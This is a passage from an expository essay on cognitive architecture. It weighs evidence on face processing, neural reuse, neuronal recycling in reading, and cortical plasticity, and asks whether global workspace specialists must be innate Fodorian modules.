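Two studies in 2003 then supported the view that people with Williams syndrome process faces normally. The larger, by Helen Tager-Flusberg and colleagues, compared 47 people with the syndrome with 39 controls of the same age. Participants had to match a single feature, shown either alone or within a whole face. When the faces were upright, the surrounding face affected both groups equally. Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues objected that this task measures the fusing of features into a whole, which nobody had claimed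 was impaired. The upside-down faces would have been more informative, but the participants with Williams syndrome did too badly on them to allow a comparison.

Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues reported three experiments in 2004. In the first, twelve adults with Williams syndrome judged photographs of faces about as accurately as controls overall, but they did worse on configuration in upright faces and were less affected by inversion. For the other two experiments, the researchers plotted how typical performance changes from childhood to adulthood and checked whether people with the syndrome fell anywhere on that path, rather than pairing each participant with a control. In a storybook task, the inversion effect emerged clearly along the typical path but only weakly in Williams syndrome. In the last experiment, which used simple drawn faces and other patterns, people with the syndrome had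 more trouble with configuration than either their age or their score on a standard face test would predict. The researchers concluded that face processing in Williams syndrome develops late and in a different way.

Deruelle's earlier study, from another laboratory, also supports this case. A later paper on emotional faces, *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces* (2017), gives a similar summary of the literature, in which accuracy in telling faces apart is normal but the evidence for an inversion effect is not strong.

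Evidence from infants is weaker. D'Souza, Cole and colleagues tested 92 infants and toddlers for *Face processing in Williams syndrome is already atypical in infancy* (2015) and analysed results from 68: 21 with Williams syndrome, 11 with Down syndrome and 36 developing typically. Each child saw the same cartoon face repeatedly, then saw it beside a version with differently shaped eyes or different spacing. If a child looked longer at one of the two faces, that would show the child had noticed a difference.

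The researchers found no effect of group or type of change on the usual measure, the share of time a child spent looking at the new face. They then applied a measure they considered more sensitive, the single longest look at each face, to the first four trials. On this measure, the typical children looked longer at the face with new spacing, and the children with Williams syndrome looked longer at the one with new eyes, though this second result only just reached the conventional threshold (p = 0.050). In a direct comparison, the groups differed reliably only in their response to the eyes. The researchers concluded that theorists can no longer use the syndrome to argue for an innate face module. The adult studies support that conclusion better than this one does.

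Even the adult studies remove only one argument for innateness. If face processing in Williams syndrome is atypical, the syndrome is no longer an example of an intact module in an otherwise atypical brain. But a nativist can say that typical children have an innate face module and that the loss of genes in Williams syndrome disturbs it. Karmiloff-Smith herself allowed that people with the syndrome might have a face-processing module that had developed along an unusual path. Finding out whether the typical module needs experience requires studying typical infants, or animals and people with unusual experience.

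### Faces in the cortex

In most adults, a small part of the fusiform gyrus called the fusiform face area responds much more strongly to faces than to other things. It lies in about the same place in each person. This regularity and cases of brain damage that impair only face recognition have long encouraged the view that evolution supplies a face module. Newborns also follow face-like patterns further with their eyes than other patterns of similar complexity.

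Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues tested the nativist view directly in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017). They raised monkeys that never saw a face, because their caretakers wore welding masks. Monkeys normally develop several patches of cortex that respond selectively to faces. The deprived monkeys did not, although they developed regions for other categories and a normal map of the visual field. They also showed no preference for looking at faces, whereas normally raised monkeys preferred faces even before their face patches had appeared. Arcaro and colleagues suggested that an animal first looks at what matters in its surroundings, and that this activity then shapes the cortex.

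This result is awkward for the fixed-architecture criterion, since an innately specified face circuit should not need exposure to faces in order to form. But, as the paper acknowledges, experience might be necessary only to maintain the patches, in which case an innate circuit could have been present and then withered from lack of use.

Heather Kosakowski and colleagues' *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway of infants* (2022) seems to favour the other side. They scanned awake infants between two and nine months old and found that regions in the same places as in adults already responded selectively to faces, scenes and bodies. Karmiloff-Smith had predicted in the 1990s that brain imaging would reveal much less differentiation in infants, and Thomas and Johnson, writing before these scans, judged that imaging results had broadly proved her right.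 The scans make the process look much faster than the gradual one Karmiloff-Smith described. But even a two-month-old has spent many hours looking at faces, so the scans limit how long learning could take without showing that it was unnecessary.

Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues scanned adults blind from birth while the participants felt 3D-printed models of faces and other objects. *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity in the lateral fusiform gyrus* (2020) reports that touching the faces produced selective responses in roughly the region where sighted people have their fusiform face area. The researchers proposed that long-range connections with other parts of the brain determine where face selectivity develops.

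This result seems to conflict with the monkey study, which suggests that seeing faces is necessary. The two can be reconciled only tentatively, since they differ in species, age and method. Blind adults have not seen faces, but they have touched their own and other people's, and have spent their lives among people who talk, laugh and turn towards them. If the region's connections make it suitable for information about faces from any sense, touch may have given the blind adults the experience of faces that the monkeys lacked.

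On this reading, early wiring largely fixes where the face specialist will be, but the specialist develops or survives only with some experience of faces. This is close to Karmiloff-Smith's idea of domain relevance, with a stronger initial bias and a faster process than she had in mind. It is still an open question whether the early wiring contains anything specifically about faces, or only connections that happen to suit them.

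### Modules that develop on an innate plan

A more general nativist reply to findings of this kind is that a module can be innate and still need experience to reach its final form. Segal's diachronic modules, for instance, develop along a genetically determined course, but the child's environment sets their parameters.

Scholl and Leslie used this idea to defend a module for "theory of mind", the ability to understand what other people think and want. Most three-year-olds fail tests in which they must predict what someone with a false belief will do, but most five-year-olds pass. Critics concluded from this change that children learn a theory about minds. Scholl and Leslie replied that the change is compatible with an innate module. The module's parameters may take time to set, or it may work from early on but depend on abilities that mature later, such as suppressing a tempting wrong answer.

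This reply refutes the claim that whatever changes during childhood can't be modular. But if a module may begin in almost any state and change in almost any way, calling it innate predicts very little. Parameters may suit word order, but they would be harder to specify for face recognition, since adults can tell apart thousands of faces and no short list of settings could include them all. The nativist might hold that only the method of comparing faces is innate. That would be consistent with much of the evidence, but it would mean that most of the information the mature specialist uses is learned.

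Fodor was unconvinced by the neural evidence. In his review of *Rethinking Innateness*, he objected that nobody knows how connections between neurons carry a belief or a concept, much as a follower of Chomsky might say of grammar. This is a better defense of innate knowledge than of innate hardwiring, because hardwiring is a claim about neurons. If a brain region needs particular experience before it becomes selective for faces, its mature circuitry is not innately specified as the fixed-architecture criterion requires, whether or not any concepts are innate.

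Fodor would not have had to give up modules if some turned out to be learned, because he never required a module to have every feature on his list. Thomas and Brady, in *Quo vadis modularity in the 2020s?*, give the example of recognising written words. People have to learn this skill, but it is fast and automatic, and brain damage can destroy it selectively. In their view, the idea of modularity was never rejected because Fodor's criteria were flexible in this way.

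### After mastery: representational redescription

Karmiloff-Smith's theory combines modularization, which makes processing more specialised, with a second process she called representational redescription. Redescription makes the knowledge inside a specialist available to the rest of the mind, so that the child can talk about it and use it for new purposes. She thought both processes went on throughout development.

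Annette Karmiloff-Smith's idea goes back to an experiment in which she and Bärbel Inhelder asked children to balance blocks on a thin metal bar, some with hidden weights at one end. Children of four and five managed by feel, shifting each block until it stayed up. Children of six and seven often did worse. They had formed the theory that things balance in the middle, so they kept centering the weighted blocks on the bar. Children of eight and nine succeeded again and, unlike the youngest, could explain that a block is sometimes heavier on one side.

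Karmiloff-Smith found another example in children's drawing. Most children of four to six can draw a person, and when she asked them to draw a person who doesn't exist, they changed the size or shape of the parts but drew them in the usual order. Older children also moved parts around, or mixed a human with an animal. She then asked eight other children of four to six to draw a man with two heads, and seven drew a second complete body to go with the second head. They evidently had a reliable procedure for drawing a person, but could only run it from start to finish.

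These children had mastered a task but could not use parts of their knowledge elsewhere. The same problem arises in a global workspace, which can broadcast only what a specialist can supply. Thomas and Brady report that Karmiloff-Smith made this connection near the end of her life, suggesting in 2015 that Dehaene's version of the workspace might be the brain basis of redescription.

Karmiloff-Smith never worked out how redescription happens. When Michael Thomas joined her research unit in 1998, she asked him to build a computer model of it, but he got stuck because the theory didn't specify the mechanism. One possibility is that a specialist that has mastered its task reorganises its own knowledge into a form other systems can use, though it is unclear what would drive it to do so when it is already succeeding. Another is that the specialist stays as it is, and its existing connections to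 other systems grow stronger once its internal states become useful to them. Thomas could not decide between the two and thought both might be involved.

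## How brain circuits take on new functions

Modularization, as Karmiloff-Smith described it, narrows the range of input that a circuit handles. Brain scans suggest that this narrowing seldom goes far enough to give an adult specialist the circuitry of its own that the fixed-architecture criterion requires. Broca's area, a patch of the left frontal lobe, is best known for its role in language, but it is also active when people prepare a movement, put actions in order, imitate other people or imagine a body in motion.

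The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson, in *Neural reuse* (2010), considered cases like this typical. He used "neural reuse" to name several theories which all hold that circuits with one function commonly acquire others during evolution or normal development, often while keeping the original one. If so, a specialist might consist largely of circuits that also belong to other specialists.

### One circuit, many coalitions

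Anderson proposes that each task engages a coalition of circuits from different parts of the brain, and that one circuit can join many coalitions. Reading a sentence and reaching for a cup might involve several of the same circuits in different combinations. To test this, Anderson examined which regions tended to be active together during different kinds of task. He found that different kinds of task used overlapping regions, but each kind had a distinctive pattern of regions working together.

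He also distinguished a circuit's "working", the low-level operation it performs, from the uses to which that operation contributes. He compared this to the reuse of software components. A sorting routine, for example, can put names in alphabetical order for an address book and rank products by price for a shop. Its working is the same in both programs, but someone who had seen only the address book would not guess the other use.

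Anderson granted that ordinary plasticity, the brain's capacity to change with experience or injury, is itself a kind of neural reuse. In the standard examples of plasticity, a region takes on a new function after losing its old one, and its internal connections may change considerably. When someone goes blind early in life, for instance, the visual cortex loses its usual input and comes to respond to touch and sound. Neural reuse does not require this loss or rewiring. A healthy circuit can acquire a new function while keeping its established one, and its internal structure may hardly change, since it may need only a new connection to other parts of the brain.

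### The massive redeployment hypothesis

Anderson's own version of reuse is about evolution. He called it the massive redeployment hypothesis, and it starts from the thought that natural selection may often favour reusing existing circuits over growing new ones. He derived three predictions:

- A typical brain region should support many functions, in quite different kinds of task.
- Regions that evolved earlier should support more functions, because they have been available for reuse for longer.
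- Abilities that evolved later should use more regions, and more widely scattered ones. By the time a late ability evolves, many useful circuits already exist, and there is little reason for them to be next to one another.

If evolution had produced a dedicated circuit for each new ability, a typical region would serve few functions. The regions that support one ability should also lie close together, since long connections use more energy.

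Anderson first tested these predictions in *Evolution of cognitive function via redeployment of brain areas*, using 135 brain-imaging experiments from an existing survey. All of them used subtraction, in which researchers measure brain activity during a task of interest and subtract the activity during a control task to isolate what is specific to the task of interest. For example, the control for reading words might be looking at meaningless shapes, which removes the activity needed just to see something.

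To measure scatter, Anderson mapped the cortex as a network in which areas that shared a border were linked. The distance between two areas was the smallest number of links between them, and a task's scatter was the average distance between the areas it activated.

| Kind of task | Experiments | Regions activated per task | Average distance between active areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 39 | 5.26 | 3.13 |
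| Perception | 42 | 4.88 | 3.71 |
| Imagery | 18 | 6.39 | 3.97 |
| Language | 36 | 7.81 | 4.82 |

Eighty-six regions were active in at least one of the 135 tasks, and each of these was active in about nine tasks on average. Fifty-seven of them were active in at least three of the four kinds of task, and only 15 were active in a single kind. A later analysis of 1,469 experiments in eleven domains, including vision, hearing, emotion, mathematics and reasoning, gave a similar result, with a typical region of cortex active in nine of the eleven.

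The predictions about evolutionary age have weaker support. Neuroscientists disagree about which parts of the cortex are older, so Anderson assumed that areas towards the back are older than areas towards the front, and admitted that this was an oversimplification. In the first dataset, areas further back took part in more tasks (r = −0.41), but position accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation. In the larger dataset, the correlation between position and the number of domains was weaker (r = −0.31). Anderson still thought the result striking because, on the traditional view, the visual areas at the back of the brain should be the most specialised.

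Language used more regions than perception or attention did, and those regions were more widely separated. No other differences in the table were statistically significant. Language surely evolved later than vision, so this fits the prediction. But the complexity of language tasks could also explain the result. Reading a word aloud involves its shape, its sound, its meaning and the movements of speech, so it might need many scattered regions regardless of when language evolved.

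Anderson thought that the workings of local circuits are relatively fixed, because new abilities recruit circuits scattered across the brain. If any circuit could easily learn any job, a new ability would recruit neighbouring circuits and save on wiring. Recruiting distant ones makes sense only if they already do something useful that the neighbours can't. Anderson therefore rejected Fodor's dedicated circuitry but kept much of its fixity, at a much smaller scale than Fodor had in mind.

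### How to measure a region's diversity

Counting domains is a crude way to measure sharing. A region that owes nearly all its activations to vision, with one stray activation in each of eight other domains, counts as active in nine, and so does a region that serves all nine equally. Anderson, Kinnison and Pessoa (2013), in *Describing functional diversity of brain regions and brain networks*, therefore worked with a region's "functional fingerprint", its profile of activations across task domains. Luiz Pessoa's review *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (2014) summarises a fingerprint with the Shannon entropy, a measure that ecologists also use for the diversity of species:

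$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here *k* is the number of domains and *p* is each domain's share of the region's activations. *H* is zero if all the activations come from one domain, and reaches its maximum, ln *k*, if every domain has an equal share. Dividing *H* by ln *k* therefore gives a normalised score between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are four domains. A region with a quarter of its activations in each has a normalised score of 1. For a second region with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first share contributes 0.250 to the sum and the others 0.230 each, so *H* is 0.940. Dividing by ln 4 (1.386) gives a normalised score of about 0.68. A simple count would give both regions four domains out of four.

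Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same formula. Anderson and Pessoa (2011), in *Quantifying the diversity of neural activations in individual brain regions*, used a measure based on the standard deviation of the shares, also scaled from 0 to 1. On that measure, the uneven region in the example scores only 0.40.

Anderson and Pessoa applied their measure of diversity to 1,138 experiments in eleven domains. They divided the brain into 78 large regions, which had an average diversity of 0.70. The left inferior temporal cortex, towards the bottom of the brain's left side, had exactly this score. About a third of its activations came from language tasks, 12 per cent each from reasoning and two kinds of memory, and the rest from other domains in smaller shares. Diversity ranged from 0.36 in an area of the right temporal lobe to 0.89 in the right inferior parietal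 cortex.

They also asked how well activity in a region predicts a person's task. If all eleven domains are equally likely beforehand, each has a probability of about 9 per cent. Seeing activity in a large region roughly tripled the probability of the domain most strongly associated with that region, to about 29 per cent on average. That is useful information, but one would expect a much higher probability if each region served a single specialist.

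When Anderson and Pessoa divided the brain into much smaller regions, average diversity fell to 0.52. This could mean that large regions contain several specialised parts, but it could also reflect a lack of data. The smaller regions had only about eleven experiments each, too few to spread evenly over eleven domains except by luck, and regions with more experiments tended to score higher. Of the 595 small regions with enough data, only two served a single domain. In both cases that domain was carrying out actions, and one of the two regions had just five experiments.

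### What overlapping activity can hide

Two tasks can activate the same region without using the same neurons. Scanners measure activity in small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, and a meta-analysis pools results from people whose brains are laid out differently. Two specialists that lie side by side in every individual could therefore easily look like one shared region.

Scans of individual participants give some support to this worry. In 2011 Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher located each participant's language regions separately, then had the same people do arithmetic, hold things in memory, listen to music and do other tasks without language. Most of the language regions responded little or not at all to these tasks. Broca's area may therefore look versatile partly because it contains language tissue close to more general-purpose tissue.

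*Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* examines patterns of brain activity during pairs of tasks that differed in one respect, such as the sense involved. By ordinary measures, several regions took part in both tasks of a pair. A finer analysis found that the pattern of activity within each region distinguished the paired tasks for at least one dimension. The paper concludes that versatile regions are mosaics of more specialised populations of neurons. This is plausible, but the patterns do not quite prove it, because a single population could also respond differently to two tasks.

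Task labels are a separate problem. Kaplan and Craver (2016), in *A registration problem for functional fingerprinting*, objected that fingerprints combine experiments with different tasks, procedures and controls, so a region may appear diverse only because the categories are loose. For instance, a "language" experiment that asks people to remember a list of words is also a memory experiment. The philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2010 that a region may be active without contributing to the task, since activity can spread between connected regions. Disrupting the region and checking whether each task suffers would provide better evidence, which meta-analyses of scans can't supply.

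These objections mean that the figure of nine domains describes regions and their activations, and probably overestimates how many domains each group of neurons serves. They do not show that circuitry is dedicated across the whole brain.

### Whether modules survive reuse

Anderson distinguished functional from anatomical modularity. A mind is functionally modular if it consists of specialized subsystems that can change more or less separately. It is also anatomically modular if each subsystem has its own small, well-defined brain region. He thought neural reuse showed anatomical modularity to be false, because one region would belong to several functional modules.

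Max Coltheart had treated anatomical modularity as a working assumption of neuropsychology, because selective losses after brain damage are hard to explain if abilities share circuits. Anderson replied that damage in one place can cause a specific deficit even in a system without modules, as in the simulations of undivided networks described earlier. He added that isolated deficits are uncommon, and that even the best-known patients often have several problems.

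The philosopher John Zerilli takes the clean cases more seriously, and argues in *Neural redundancy and its relation to neural reuse* that redundancy explains them better than traditional modules do. If the brain holds several similar circuits that perform much the same operation, one might take part in reading and another in recognising tools. An injury to the first would then impair reading and spare tool recognition, although neither circuit performs an operation peculiar to its task.

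Anderson also thought that widespread reuse counted against massive modularity, the view of many evolutionary psychologists that the whole mind consists of modules. J. Brendan Ritchie and Peter Carruthers disagreed in *Massive modularity is consistent with most forms of neural reuse*, a commentary printed with his article. Carruthers defends a version of massive modularity that had always allowed modules to share parts. The commentary argues that modules in this loose sense are compatible with the kinds of reuse that the data support, and incompatible only with a stronger form of reuse.

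Anderson and Pessoa's case depends on distinguishing a circuit's local operation from its wider uses. If a circuit always performs the same operation, two modules can share it and still differ, because each combines it with other circuits for a different purpose. If the operation changed with each combination, it would be much harder to say what the circuit contributed to any of them. Anderson and Pessoa conceded that their scans fit either a constant or a changing operation. Late-evolving abilities use circuits scattered across the brain, which favours a constant operation, but only as strongly as it supports the redeployment hypothesis in general.

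Even with a constant operation, sharing weakens modularity in one respect. Evolutionary psychologists like modules partly because selection can improve one without disturbing the others. A change to a shared circuit affects every module that includes it, just as a new version of the sorting routine would affect both the address book and the shop. (Sharing may also have a cost when two tasks need the same circuit at once.)

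Zerilli expects little of the traditional module to survive. He thinks the best remaining candidates are something like cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle described in the 1950s. A column might handle one aspect of detecting edges, but nothing as large as vision or language. Even columns might not qualify as modules if the surrounding network has too much influence on what they do. A unit this small makes an odd specialist for a workspace, because the contributions a workspace needs, such as a recognised face or an understood sentence, would have to come from coalitions of units.

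### Reading as a recycled skill

The redeployment hypothesis is about evolution, so a circuit with several uses could still be innate in all of them. But natural selection can hardly have produced a specialist circuit for reading, because writing is only a little over five thousand years old and for most of that time few people could read. Skilled readers do have such a circuit, and Thomas and Brady used it as their example of a module that people have to learn.

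A small area on the underside of the left hemisphere, known as the visual word form area, responds strongly to written words. It lies in nearly the same place in different people, whether they read an alphabet or Chinese characters. A regular location was one of the signs that encouraged Fodor and others to think of modules as innate, but this area has one even though children learn to read at school.

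In *Cultural recycling of cortical maps* (2007), the workspace theorist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen used their theory of neuronal recycling to explain how brain circuits take on new functions. On this theory, infants already have an organised visual cortex, with strong constraints on what each part can do. A cultural skill needs a "neuronal niche", a set of circuits whose existing function is similar enough to what the skill requires and that are plastic enough to change. Learning the skill repurposes some of these circuits but never entirely erases their earlier organisation. For reading, a suitable niche would be visual cortex that is good at distinguishing fine shapes and has connections to the language areas.

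The theory explains why young children often confuse *b* and *d* or write whole words backwards. The visual system tends to treat mirror images as the same object, which is useful because a predator may face either way, but *b* and *d* are different letters. Dehaene and Cohen interpret the children's mistakes as traces of the visual system's older function, which learners have to overcome.

Unlike the redeployment Anderson hypothesizes, neuronal recycling happens within a lifetime, and the new function may impair the old one because both compete for the same tissue. Under redeployment, a circuit could gain a new function without impairing the old one.

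Dehaene and colleagues looked for the competition in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010). They scanned 63 adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. During the scans, participants saw written material, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards, and heard speech. In better readers, the word area responded more strongly to writing and slightly less to faces. Literacy also went with stronger responses in other visual areas and in an area that processes speech sounds.

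Most of these differences were also present in people who had learned to read as adults, so this part of the cortex can still be recruited after childhood. But the study compared different people, so it did not observe any individual's face responses shrink as their reading improved. People who learn to read also usually get other schooling, which could explain some of the differences.

### Words, faces and limbs in children's brains

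For *Cortical recycling in high-level visual cortex during childhood development* (2021), Marisa Nordt, Kalanit Grill-Spector and colleagues scanned the same 29 children repeatedly over one to five years, starting when they were between 5 and 12. The children looked at pictures from several categories, including faces, limbs and strings of characters. The researchers tracked how selective each part of the cortex was, meaning how much more strongly it responded to one category than to the others.

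As the children grew older, the regions selective for faces and for characters expanded and became more selective, while limb-selective regions shrank and became less selective. The cortex that lost selectivity for limbs gained it for words or faces. Nordt and colleagues concluded that children's brains recycle limb-selective cortex, which is a more drastic change than the slight competition with faces in the literacy study.

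It is less clear whether the child loses any ability as a result. Other parts of the visual cortex also respond to limbs, and a weaker preference in one place does not mean that a teenager has become worse at recognising a hand. The timing does not show what caused the change either. Perhaps children come to spend more time looking at words and faces.

A smaller study of children starting to read found no such takeover. For *The emergence of the visual word form* (2018), Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz, Karla Monzalvo and Stanislas Dehaene scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their first year at school. Within months, responses to words appeared in cortex that had earlier shown a weak preference for tools. That cortex kept its preference for tools and added a stronger response to words, while responses to other categories stayed largely stable. This is closer to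 Anderson's account, in which a circuit gains a new use and keeps its original one.

Both results could be right, since ten children in their first school year might not show a slow change over later childhood. More importantly, the studies agree that a specialist for words appears when children learn to read, in cortex that already responded to other things.

Early wiring seems to determine where this happens. Zeynep Saygin, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues reported in 2016 that the connections of children's visual cortex at age five, before they could read, predicted where the word area would be in the same children at eight. A genetic plan for reading cannot have guided that wiring. Something similar may be true of faces, judging by the blind adults described earlier, whose face-selective cortex responded to touch.

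### Is cortical reorganisation real?

Tamar Makin and John Krakauer think neuroscientists have greatly exaggerated the cortex's ability to change its function. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), they re-examined classic studies of injury, amputation and the loss of a sense, and argued that preserved tissue does not take on a function unrelated to its original one.

In one of the best-known experiments, from the 1980s, Michael Merzenich and colleagues amputated fingers from monkeys and later mapped the part of the cortex that handles touch. The patch that used to respond to the missing finger now responded to the neighbouring fingers. Makin and Krakauer point out that such maps are "winner-takes-all", meaning they show only the finger that produces the strongest response in each patch. If the patch had responded weakly to the neighbouring fingers all along, removing the strongest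 input would change the map without giving the patch any new ability. Learning and other adjustments may then strengthen these existing inputs.

Makin and Krakauer offer a similar account of blindness. In a 1997 study by Leonardo Cohen and colleagues, magnetic pulses to the visual cortex caused people who had been blind from an early age to make mistakes in reading Braille. The cortex was therefore contributing to a task based on touch, but the study doesn't establish what it contributed. The result is compatible with Makin and Krakauer's account, because the cortex might perform an operation on spatial patterns that it could always have performed, whichever sense supplied the patterns.

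People learn to read print without an injury, and studies of literate adults and schoolchildren show changes in the brain's responses. Makin and Krakauer would reject the inference from these changes that the visual cortex has learned a fundamentally different kind of computation. The word area's older function also involved recognising complicated shapes, so their position is compatible with a modest form of neuronal recycling. Dehaene and Cohen required a circuit whose existing function was already close to the new one, and Anderson argued that the workings of local circuits are hard to change, so all of these researchers would agree that there are limits to what cortex can learn.

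### The nativist answer to plasticity

The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis argued in *Concept nativism and neural plasticity* (2015) that even if circuits can take on functions that evolution did not prepare, this does not show that the mind has little innate structure. They held that plasticity does not undermine nativism about concepts, and that the neurological evidence, examined in detail, supports it.

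A nativist can accept that experience changes the cortex, as long as there are innate limits on how it changes. In 2000, Martha Farah and colleagues described a boy whose case may illustrate such a limit. Meningitis damaged his brain when he was one day old. At 16 he was severely impaired at recognising faces but much better with other objects, although he had seen faces all his life. If any healthy piece of visual cortex could learn to specialise in faces with enough practice, the healthy visual cortex he had left should have done so.

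Although it involves only one patient, the case is good evidence against unlimited plasticity. It is weaker evidence that the damaged tissue contained innate knowledge of faces, because Karmiloff-Smith's domain-relevant circuits could produce the same outcome if the damage destroyed the only tissue with the right connections and no other region was suited well enough to replace it.

Laurence and Margolis defend innate concepts, and their argument can succeed without lending much support to the fixed-architecture criterion. For example, someone could be born with a concept of number and still learn to read using visual cortex that previously responded most strongly to tools.

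### Origin, changeability and dedication

Evidence for neural reuse bears differently on each part of Fodor's fixed-architecture criterion, although it is sometimes used as a general argument against his modules. Meta-analyses of brain scans make it unlikely that each specialist has a large dedicated region, though specialists may still be separated more finely within regions. These analyses don't show whether specialists evolved or were learned, because evolution may have produced the shared circuits and all their traditional uses. If Anderson is right that the workings of local circuits are fixed, reuse even limits how much the architecture can change.

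The literacy studies bear most directly on where specialists come from, since no genetic programme can have specified one for reading. The adults who learned to read late also show that a mature brain can still acquire a specialist. The studies are less decisive about whether a specialist needs its own dedicated tissue. The word area becomes more selective with practice, but in the six-year-olds it also kept its earlier preference, so a learned specialist can share tissue with another function.

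Nordt and colleagues' results are evidence of changeability over several years of childhood. A nativist could attribute the shift from limbs to faces to maturation on an innate timetable, but could not explain the shift to words that way. Makin and Krakauer's objections apply to changeability too, but they concern limits on what a circuit can come to compute, and a circuit within those limits could still acquire new inputs and partners. A reading specialist could therefore have a learned function and a largely innate location, in cortex whose basic operation has changed very little.

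## What a global workspace requires of its specialists

Skilled readers process printed words even when they are unaware of seeing them. In *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) cited research in which words that people could not consciously see still set off a sequence of perceptual, semantic and motor processing that reached the primary motor cortex. Global workspace theory predicts that specialists work in this way, without awareness, and reading depends on a specialist that people acquire at school.

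A learned specialist may not be able to do everything a workspace needs. A specialist must do its own work without the workspace while other specialists do theirs, produce a result that can compete for entry, and use what the workspace broadcasts. Fodor's conditions would be justified if any of these jobs required a specialist to be innate, to run a process with no simpler parts, or to develop on a fixed timetable.

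### Working without the workspace

A process can run without the workspace if each of its steps leads directly to the next. Either genes or practice might set up the connections that allow this, and the connections would work the same way in both cases. With practice, for example, a reader who once sounded out words letter by letter, with full attention, comes to take them in at a glance.

Such a process may have any number of parts, but its job restricts how they communicate. Baars listed some components of skilled reading, including letter and word recognition, eye movement control, the conversion of letters into sounds, and the analysis of syntax and meaning. These can form one reading specialist as long as they pass results directly to each other. If they could communicate only through the workspace, reading would use up the workspace's small capacity, and it would make more sense to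 call them several specialists.

A fixed timetable for acquiring a specialist matters even less, because the workspace needs the specialist to work only after the person has acquired it. Until then, the person can often do the task slowly and with effort.

### Producing a result that can compete

A result enters the workspace if it is strong or relevant enough to win the competition and has a form that the workspace can take up. The products of learning can meet both conditions. Mashour and colleagues describe "concept cells" in the human temporal lobe, which respond to particular pictures and words, such as "Bill Clinton", after 300 to 400 milliseconds. The cells fire more strongly and for longer when the person consciously perceives the stimulus. A written name can reach these cells only through reading, so at least one learned specialist must contribute, even if, as a nativist could say,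 the specialist for recognising people is innate and learning only fills its store of faces and names.

Innateness might still give the specialists' results a compatible form from the start, if genes built every specialist to a common plan. Specialists that develop at different times and from different experiences could each end up with a code that the others cannot use.

Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai addressed this problem in a 2021 proposal for building a global workspace in an AI system, a proposal that *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2024) discusses in detail. Each specialist has its own "latent space", a layer of representation trained to capture the key elements of one domain, such as the features of visual objects or the meanings of words. This training gives the specialists mismatched codes, and the workspace, a further latent space, learns to translate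 between them. So a workspace needs compatible codes, but compatibility can also be learned rather than coming from an innate common plan.

### Using what the workspace broadcasts

The workspace's contents must be able to change what a specialist does. Learned specialists can clearly meet this requirement. Reading is learned, for example, and you read the second line of a letter differently if a friend tells you it contains a spelling mistake. Of the features on Fodor's list, encapsulation is the most likely to prevent this influence, and it is separate from innateness and hardwiring.

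A developmental timetable might seem more important here, because broadcasting depends on long-range connections that start to form early. According to Mashour and colleagues, all the major long-distance tracts are in place at birth, though still immature. One experiment with babies of 5, 12 and 15 months found a late brain wave that resembled ignition in adults. It began about 900 milliseconds after the stimulus in the youngest babies and about 750 milliseconds in the older ones, compared with about 300 in adults.

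A brain wave of this kind does not prove that babies have a working global broadcast. But if they do, the workspace is running years before a child learns to read, and it must be able to take on new specialists later. Higher-order regions and their long-range connections keep maturing for decades, so the workspace network follows a developmental timetable at least as much as its specialists do.

### What workspace theorists say about learned specialists

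Baars took his definition of a processor partly from Fodor. His 1988 book defines a processor as "a relatively unitary, organized set of processes" that serve a particular function. The definition leaves out innateness, and Baars also suggested thinking of processors as "specialized skills that have become highly practiced, automatic, and unconscious". He can't have meant this to cover every case, since his examples from the brain include the control of blood chemistry and of sleep, which are not practised skills. He evidently thought that a workspace could draw on both practised and unpractised processors.

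One of Baars's main examples is the word-recognition system, which Seidenberg also considered encapsulated. In the experiments Baars described, people heard a fragment such as "They all rose" and then decided as quickly as possible whether "flower" or "stood" was an English word. "Rose" is a verb in this sentence, so it should help only with "stood", but for the first few hundred milliseconds the sentence made no difference. Baars concluded that the system works independently of context during that time, and added that it had "presumably developed over many years of practice".

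He also rejected the idea that specialists have no simpler parts. He thought people learn a new skill only when their existing skills fail, and build it mostly from old components with a few new ones. A specialist for syntax may contain one for noun phrases, which may contain one for the complicated behaviour of the word "the".

Later accounts of the theory give less detail about where specialists come from. Baars and Franklin (2003) assumed only that the brain "can be viewed as a collection of distributed specialized networks". Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), wrote of "modular cerebral networks". They held that people need consciousness for certain tasks, including new combinations of mental operations, which implies that the networks can carry out familiar combinations without it.

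Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) come closest to Fodor. They cite *The Modularity of Mind*, assign each processor to a distinct area of cortex, and write that local connections "encapsulate" the information the processor needs, but they do not claim that the processors are innate. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) again referred his audience to Fodor when he described Baars's processors, such as those for face recognition and spatial orientation. Given his theory of neuronal recycling, he can hardly think that all specialists are innate.

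### How practice produces a specialist

Baars (1997), in *Neural hypotheses derived from Global Workspace Theory*, listed "automaticity with practice" among the phenomena the theory should explain. Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published the best-known experiments on automaticity in 1977. Participants memorised up to four characters and then looked for them in a rapid series of displays, each with up to four characters.

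In the "varied mapping" condition, a character could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. Search became slower and less accurate as the number of characters increased, even after long practice. In the "consistent mapping" condition, targets were never distractors, and after practice the number of characters made little difference, as if people could check them all at once.

One of the experiments divided the consonants into two sets, B to L and Q to Z. Targets always came from one set and distractors from the other, and people improved greatly over 2,100 trials. The researchers then swapped the sets. Performance fell below its original level and took nearly a thousand trials to return to it. In another experiment, people were distracted by letters they had practised finding, even when those letters appeared in positions they were trying to ignore.

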